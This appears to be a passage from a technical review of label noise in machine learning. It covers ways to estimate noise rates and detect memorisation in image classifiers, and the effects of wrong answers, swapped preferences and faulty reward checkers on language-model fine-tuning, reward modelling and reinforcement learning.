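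A noisy validation set had to be about ten times as large as the susceptibility batch to predict test accuracy equally well. It also gives no information about memorisation itself, since some networks trained with few wrong labels had memorised all of them and still had high test accuracy. However, the thresholds used with susceptibility are averages over a collection of trained networks, so someone with a single run can see susceptibility rise but has no fixed level that indicates memorisation.

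### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Held-out examples give an upper limit on the noise rate, ε. Chen and colleagues proved that, under the conditions above, no classifier can match more than a fraction 1 − ε of the noisy labels in the long run. If a network's predictions differ from 42% of the labels in a large noisy validation set, the noise rate is at most about 42%. With 1,000 examples, the limit must be 4.8 percentage points higher to hold with 99% probability.

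The limit is closer to the true noise rate when the network has learned the task better. In the MNIST runs at 40% noise, the network's best clean accuracy was 96.5%, for which Toner and Storkey's formula gives a disagreement of 41.9%. Yuan and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 81.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, which gives 50.1%, ten points too high. The limit can also fail for human errors. If most annotators make the same mistake on one kind of image, the network can learn it and agree with the wrong labels.

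The two-hump models described earlier can be used to estimate the noise rate from the training losses. The estimate is the average probability, over all examples, of belonging to the high-loss hump (*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*). The shape chosen for the humps matters. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, many losses were close to zero, and *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) reports that beta distributions fitted the losses better than Gaussians.

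The losses of clean and wrongly labelled examples form two humps, which merge as the network memorises the wrong labels. Adding up each example's losses over all epochs keeps the groups apart for longer. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Dynamic Loss Thresholding* (2021) instead fits the two humps to the difference between each example's early and late loss. This difference is large for wrongly labelled examples because their loss starts high and ends low. Hard clean examples can show the same pattern, which would make the estimated share of wrong labels too high.

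A third way to estimate the share of wrong labels is to count the examples where the model confidently disagrees with the label, as Confident Learning does. Rank Pruning, a two-class method described in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020), estimates the share of wrong labels in each class, removes that share of the class's examples, starting with those whose labels the model is least confident in, and reweights the rest.

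A count of flagged labels misses some wrong labels and includes some correct ones, and these errors partly cancel. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it flags 80 + 45 = 125, an estimate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%. If only 10 are wrong, it flags about 58, an estimate of 5.8% when the true rate is 1%. An estimate near the true rate therefore doesn't mean that the flagged labels are the wrong ones, and when the estimate is low, most of the flagged labels may be correct.

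Of the methods described earlier, the beta mixture flagged far too many labels in the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, while the relabelling test flagged fewer than half as many labels as were wrong in CIFAR-100N.

### Whether clean but difficult data look the same

A clean dataset can produce the same training curves as a noisy one if many of its examples are ambiguous. Suppose a tenth of the photographs in a dataset are so blurred that each could equally well show a cat or a dog, and the labels record what the animals really were. A second dataset has identical photographs, but all the blurred animals were cats and annotators guessed the labels. The network sees the same images with the same mixture of labels, so its losses, gradients and predictions would follow the same course. Distinguishing the two datasets would require information from outside the run, such as better photographs or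 more careful annotators.

Some estimates of the noise rate deliberately count uncertainty about the correct class along with wrong labels. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) estimates the noise rate from how well models of each class can reconstruct an image. Its definition of noise includes this uncertainty, so it first estimates the "intrinsic" noise of a dataset, before any errors are added.

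Learning rare examples with clear labels should not reduce accuracy on new data, which makes them easier to distinguish from errors. On MNIST, test accuracy barely fell after its peak with clean labels but dropped sharply with wrong ones. A large fall in held-out accuracy is therefore better evidence of wrong labels than a group of examples with high losses, although ordinary overfitting to a small dataset can also cause such a fall. Labels can also be wrong without a fall in accuracy, since the large, deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gained nothing from early stopping even with many random labels.

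A stopping rule can also stop training when the labels are correct, so stopping is not in itself evidence of wrong labels. On clean MNIST labels, Label Wave without smoothing stopped at a median epoch of 12, 19 or 37, depending on how long it waited for a new minimum. This did little harm to accuracy.

Baygorrea and Gomes found that, with stochastic gradient descent, every noisy run ended training with a higher average complexity than every clean run. But the clean runs had fitted all their labels far sooner, so they had much longer to become confident. At equal training loss, complexity was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high in the noisy runs. The researchers also had clean runs on the same images for comparison, which someone with an unchecked dataset doesn't have.

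Checking a small sample by hand is a more direct way to find out whether a dataset contains errors. If a careful annotator relabels 300 randomly chosen examples and finds no mistakes, the noise rate is very probably below 1%.

### Signals during the run and afterwards

Any method that looks for a peak or a minimum can recognise it only after the curve has turned, so the person training the network has to save checkpoints and wait. Waiting longer reduces the risk of stopping at a temporary dip but uses more computing time.

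| Signal | What it needs besides the training data and logs | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised fraction | True labels | During the run |
| Noisy validation accuracy | Held-out examples with similar label errors | During the run, after a wait |
| Prediction changes (Label Wave) | Nothing | During the run, after a wait |
| Gradient–weight alignment | Nothing | During the run, after a wait |
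| Susceptibility | One batch of unlabelled inputs | During the run, but the threshold needs other runs |
| Peak in complexity | Nothing | After the peak, and only at low rates of symmetric noise |
| Two humps in the losses | Nothing | After early learning and before much memorisation |
| Early loss minus late loss | Nothing | After memorisation |
| Effective rank of gradients | Nothing | So far, only afterwards |
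| Distance from initialisation | The starting weights | Afterwards, by comparison with similar runs |

The researchers who tracked the effective rank identified the start of its rise only in retrospect, and distance from initialisation has no known threshold.

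## Wrong labels in the training of language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers trained with tens or hundreds of passes over their data. Language models are trained in several stages, each with its own kind of label, and most stages use each example only once or a few times.

### What counts as a label

In pretraining, a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The label is the token that comes next, so the false statement "42 + 58 = 137" ends with a wrong label. A noise rate is hard to define here because most text could continue in many acceptable ways.

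In fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of prompts and answers, and the answer is the label. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) attributes wrong answers to annotators' mistakes, faulty preprocessing and automatic data collection.

In preference training, an annotator compares two replies and labels the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. These labels can be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to choose between replies and justify their choices. On some trials the justification page showed the reply they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Some developers use clicks and likes instead of comparisons, and *CleanRM* (2026) proposes a correction for errors in such feedback. Wu also recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference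 dataset, had marked the wrong reply as preferred in nearly half of all examples.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a checker rewards the correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish errors in the reference answer from errors made by the checker. For example, a checker that only compares text would reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the reference answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal.

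### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks were to judge whether a review was positive, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. The researchers replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers with wrong ones. In separate runs, they left the answers unchanged and put typing or grammatical errors into the inputs.

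| Task | Model | Correct data | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% of inputs with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy, %) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions (F1, %) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
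| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong answers did far more damage than errors in the inputs, but the individual figures are unreliable. When the researchers repeated the Llama-2 review task at 40% noise with three other random seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The wrong labels also seem to have been unusually harmful. In a separate test, GPT-2's accuracy at 40% noise was 82.3% when the researchers corrupted randomly chosen examples, and 75.5%, the figure in the table, when they corrupted the most influential ones.

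The researchers also compared the hidden states (the internal values at each layer) of models fine-tuned on clean and noisy data. They used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same structure. The hidden states stayed similar in early layers but diverged in later ones, while attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others, changed little. As with the image classifiers above, this doesn't show where a model stores the wrong answers. Hidden states changed even for inputs whose predictions stayed the same. For Qwen2 on reviews at 40% noise, the similarity at the last layer was 0.61 for these test reviews, compared with 0.26 for those whose predictions changed.

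These runs mostly lasted two or three epochs, too short to show distinct phases of learning. The same paper describes an older result by Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022), who fine-tuned BERT on noisy labels to find names in text. They identified fitting, settling and memorisation phases. Performance levels off in the settling phase, much as in the "apex" phase that Lin and Bradic saw in image classifiers.

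Systematic wrong answers affect training differently from scattered ones because they follow a rule the model can learn. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to reproduce the mistakes of students with particular misconceptions. As the models learned the mistakes, they got worse at solving problems correctly, though mixing in correct examples reduced this decline. The models learned the misconceptions only when the training examples included intermediate steps as well as final answers.

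### Recalling a wrong answer after working out the right one

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied what happens inside a language model when it memorises a wrong answer. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 5% of the training answers wrong in the main experiments:

- **Four-digit addition.** The model completed sums such as "3012+2473=". There were 40,000 training sums. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the true one, so partial addition could not produce it.
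- **Two-hop reasoning.** The training text stated facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen". The model then had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A wrong answer named a random person.

The addition model first learned to add. By step 4,000, after about 200 passes over the data, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums labelled with wrong answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end it had memorised nearly all of them while still adding unseen numbers almost perfectly. The two-hop model followed the same order, though less completely. The modular arithmetic networks described earlier did the opposite, fitting wrong answers before they found the rule.

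Du and colleagues examined what the trained model computed before giving a wrong answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the hidden state of an earlier layer. In the third of the addition model's four layers, the logit lens gave the true first digit for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, roughly what guessing would give. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In the two-hop model, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of a middle layer recovered the true person for more than 30% of the wrongly labelled questions, against 5% for guessing.

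This shows that the true answer was present, but not that the model used it. The two-hop task allowed a direct test. To answer the question about Adam properly, the model has to identify Drew, the "bridge" person, but it could recall a memorised answer without doing so. Du and colleagues removed the bridge person from the hidden states in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to identify the bridge person from the hidden states of one layer.
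2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on, and repeat until a new classifier is right less than 10% of the time.
3. Put the altered hidden states back into the model and let it finish the calculation.

The model then became much less likely to give the memorised wrong answer, especially when the researchers altered the third layer. The drop was even larger for correct answers to unseen questions. Recall therefore depended partly on an intermediate result that it did not logically need.

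Du and colleagues next tested whether the model stored wrong answers like entries in a table, which can be looked up only with the complete key. They disabled attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by forcing each token to attend only to itself. In the two-hop model, disabling any of the heads that read the person or the relations greatly reduced correct reasoning but reduced recall of the wrong answers less. In the addition model, the heads that read the thousands digits mattered most for adding, while recall also depended on the heads that read the hundreds digits. Recall seems to combine many weak clues, so the model can still recall the answer after losing one of them.

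The last experiment compared the finished addition model with a copy saved at step 1,000, before it had memorised the errors. For 3536 + 4028, the training answer was 6108 instead of 7564. One neuron normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this problem was 2.07 in the early copy but 0.18 in the finished model, although its responses to other problems had kept roughly the same pattern. When the researchers inserted the early copy's neuron activations into the finished model, recall of wrong answers dropped sharply and accuracy on unseen problems returned to 100%.

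These interventions show that memorised errors can be small adjustments to a working calculation. This helps explain why training on 5% wrong answers did so little harm to accuracy on new sums. Deleting the parts of a model that store errors could also damage its reasoning, because the errors and the reasoning share components. But the models were small and trained for hundreds of epochs without pretraining, and they answered without writing out steps. Du and colleagues found the same order of computation in a 0.5-billion-weight model also trained from scratch, but they did not test models that write out their reasoning.

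### Wrong preferences

A reward model gives each reply a score r. When an annotator prefers reply w to reply l, the loss is −ln σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Swapping the label reverses the direction of the update.

If 80% of annotators would prefer reply A to reply B, the model that best fits their choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If 20% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons, and the gap in the best fit falls to 0.75. The model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on clean comparisons need not change.

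Wu's experiments fit this calculation. He trained reward models for one epoch on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, with up to 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average lead on clean test pairs for a model with 86 million weights, and swapping about 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Yet swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and no better than chance with 50% swapped.

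Errors on close comparisons did more harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the smaller model disagreed with the clean one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest leads. One likely reason is that swapping every close pair creates a consistent false pattern, which random errors do not. Real errors may be more like the swaps of close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noisy preferences are common in public datasets whatever the source of the annotations, and that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

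*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports modest losses from random errors. After five epochs of training, a reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench test was 84.3% with no added noise, 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% with 100%. Some random labels are right by chance, so the true noise rates were lower.

Reward models can also help correct the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranks pairs by how much higher the preferred reply scores than the other, averaged over several reward models, and judges most of the lowest 10% to be mislabelled. Reversing those labels made training settle after about 5,000 steps instead of 10,000. *RLTHF* (2025) reverses the labels that conflict with a reward model's scores, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a set of summaries. Language models trained on the data with these reversals improved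 more than those trained on the original labels.

Reversing labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reversed labels are wrong. This is more likely for the most doubtful 10% of labels than for the 40% that *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reversed, which did not solve the problem.

### Wrong rewards

In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

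Suppose the reference answer is wrong, and of the model's eight answers, five are right, two match the reference and one is wrong in another way. The two matching answers get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including all the right ones, get −0.58. If no answer had matched the reference, every reward would be zero and the problem would have no effect on training. A wrong reference answer therefore affects training only if the model sometimes writes it, whereas a wrong label in classification affects training every time it appears.

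Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested both cases. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 800 mathematics problems. Some wrong references were strings the model was unlikely to write, and others were wrong answers it had just produced. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with and without a correction method described below. Before training, its average was 24.8%.

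| Wrong references | Model unlikely to write them | Same, with correction | Model does write them | Same, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

At 90% noise, wrong references that the model did write left it worse than before training.

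Researchers disagree about how well reinforcement learning tolerates wrong answers in its training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results when 60% of the answers were wrong, but at 90% the model did worse than after training on a single correct example. An earlier study by Shao and colleagues found that models learned well even when every answer was supposedly wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-weight model. Its accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format worked about as well as training on entirely wrong answers.

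Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five large models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Other results look more reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model to write code and randomly reversed the rewards of whole groups of answers. The average score was within one percentage point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and much lower from 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

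Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its clean value, the same factor as in the two-cloud model described earlier. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem appeared, so the model had no fixed wrong answer to learn. Wrong reference answers stay the same throughout training, which may be why Zhu and Kang's results are worse.

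The kind of checker error also matters. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers is

$$\frac{1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}}{\sigma},$$

where δ<sub>FN</sub> is the share of right answers that the checker rejects, δ<sub>FP</sub> is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If four in five answers are wrong, the gap is 2.5 with a perfect checker. It falls to 2.3 if the checker rejects 10% of right answers and to 2.0 if it accepts 10% of wrong ones, because wrongly accepted answers also increase σ. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), where a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 48.4% with a perfect checker, the score fell to 47.8% with 10% wrong rejections and to 46.8% with 10% wrong acceptances.

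If the error rates are known, the rewards can be corrected in principle. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of checked answers. But Zhu and Kang found no consistent gain from a similar correction, even with the true noise rate. They argue that such methods assume errors are independent of the question, whereas real errors depend on it.

### What a reinforcement learning run reveals

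Reinforcement learning often returns to the same problem several times, so it does leave a record for each one. In the runs of Yang and colleagues, the most common of the model's answers to each problem became more accurate at about the same rate early on, whether the reference was right or wrong. Later, the problems with wrong references fell behind. This resembles early learning in image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues use it to correct labels during training:

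1. Train for five epochs, recording the most common answer to each problem and the share of attempts that gave it.
2. Fit a straight line to that share over time.
3. Replace the reference with the current most common answer if the line slopes upwards steeply enough and this answer has also been the most common one overall.

At 50% noise, more than 90% of the answers the method selected were right. The correction raised accuracy in every row of the table above. But the method relies on the model favouring the right answer. If the model becomes steadily more confident in a mistake, the method would replace a correct reference with that mistake.

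Selecting examples with a small loss, the standard method for images, lowered average accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% at 50% noise with wrong answers that the model itself had written. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the answers to a problem got the same reward. The model then learns nothing from the problem, and the small loss is not evidence that the reference is right.

The average reward over a whole run isn't a reliable warning of wrong labels, which can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which answers the model can easily produce. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on wrong answers than on correct ones, because the wrong answers came from the untrained model itself and were easy to reproduce. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used models' own common mistakes as wrong references, but most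 of its models earned less reward as noise rose. For Llama on mathematics, the reward curves were nearly the same at every noise rate from 0 to 90%, although its test results got worse from 50%. Qwen models, pretrained on more mathematics, kept their gains on mathematics and science at up to 70% noise.

### When each example appears only once

Most detection scores described earlier average a signal over many epochs. Wu's reward models trained for one epoch, and most of the fine-tuned models above trained for two or three, so a per-epoch curve would have one to three points. Forgetting counts and learning times mean little with so few points, and training may end before the network memorises the wrong labels.

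In a single pass, the model has not trained on an example when that example first appears, so a low loss can't come from having memorised the label unless the data contain a near copy. However, the model improves during the pass, so an early example gets a higher loss than an equally good one that appears later. Scoring all the examples with one saved checkpoint avoids this problem. An early checkpoint worked well in the image experiments of Li, Fan and colleagues, but those experiments don't show how well it would work on instructions or preferences.

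Direct tests of trajectory scores on instruction or preference data are scarce. The closest evidence comes from methods that replace the missing curve with something else:

- **Several models instead of several epochs.** *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* averages over reward models, as described above. Wu compared groups of five models trained from different seeds and detected even 10% swapped labels. That test shows that a dataset has been corrupted but not which labels are wrong, and it needs clean models for comparison.
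- **Gradients from the finished model.** *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) uses self-influence, which is an influence function applied to an example's own loss. A high value suggests that the model has bent to fit that one example. The method ranked mislabelled examples highly when 10% of the labels were wrong, but in an ordinary classification test and not on language-model data.
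- **Tracing a known fault.** The researchers behind *f-INE* (2025) added biased instructions about Joe Biden and abortion to a fine-tuning dataset, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on it and estimated how much each example had influenced the model's attitude to those topics. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset would not know which behaviour to trace.

Answers in mathematics and code can also be checked without any training signal. To find correct answers in Shao's "wrong" data, Zhu and Kang asked a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, to list every valid answer to each problem. They used a symbolic checker to compare each answer in the data with the list, and had another model judge the remaining cases. They inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found no errors, which puts its error rate below about 3%.
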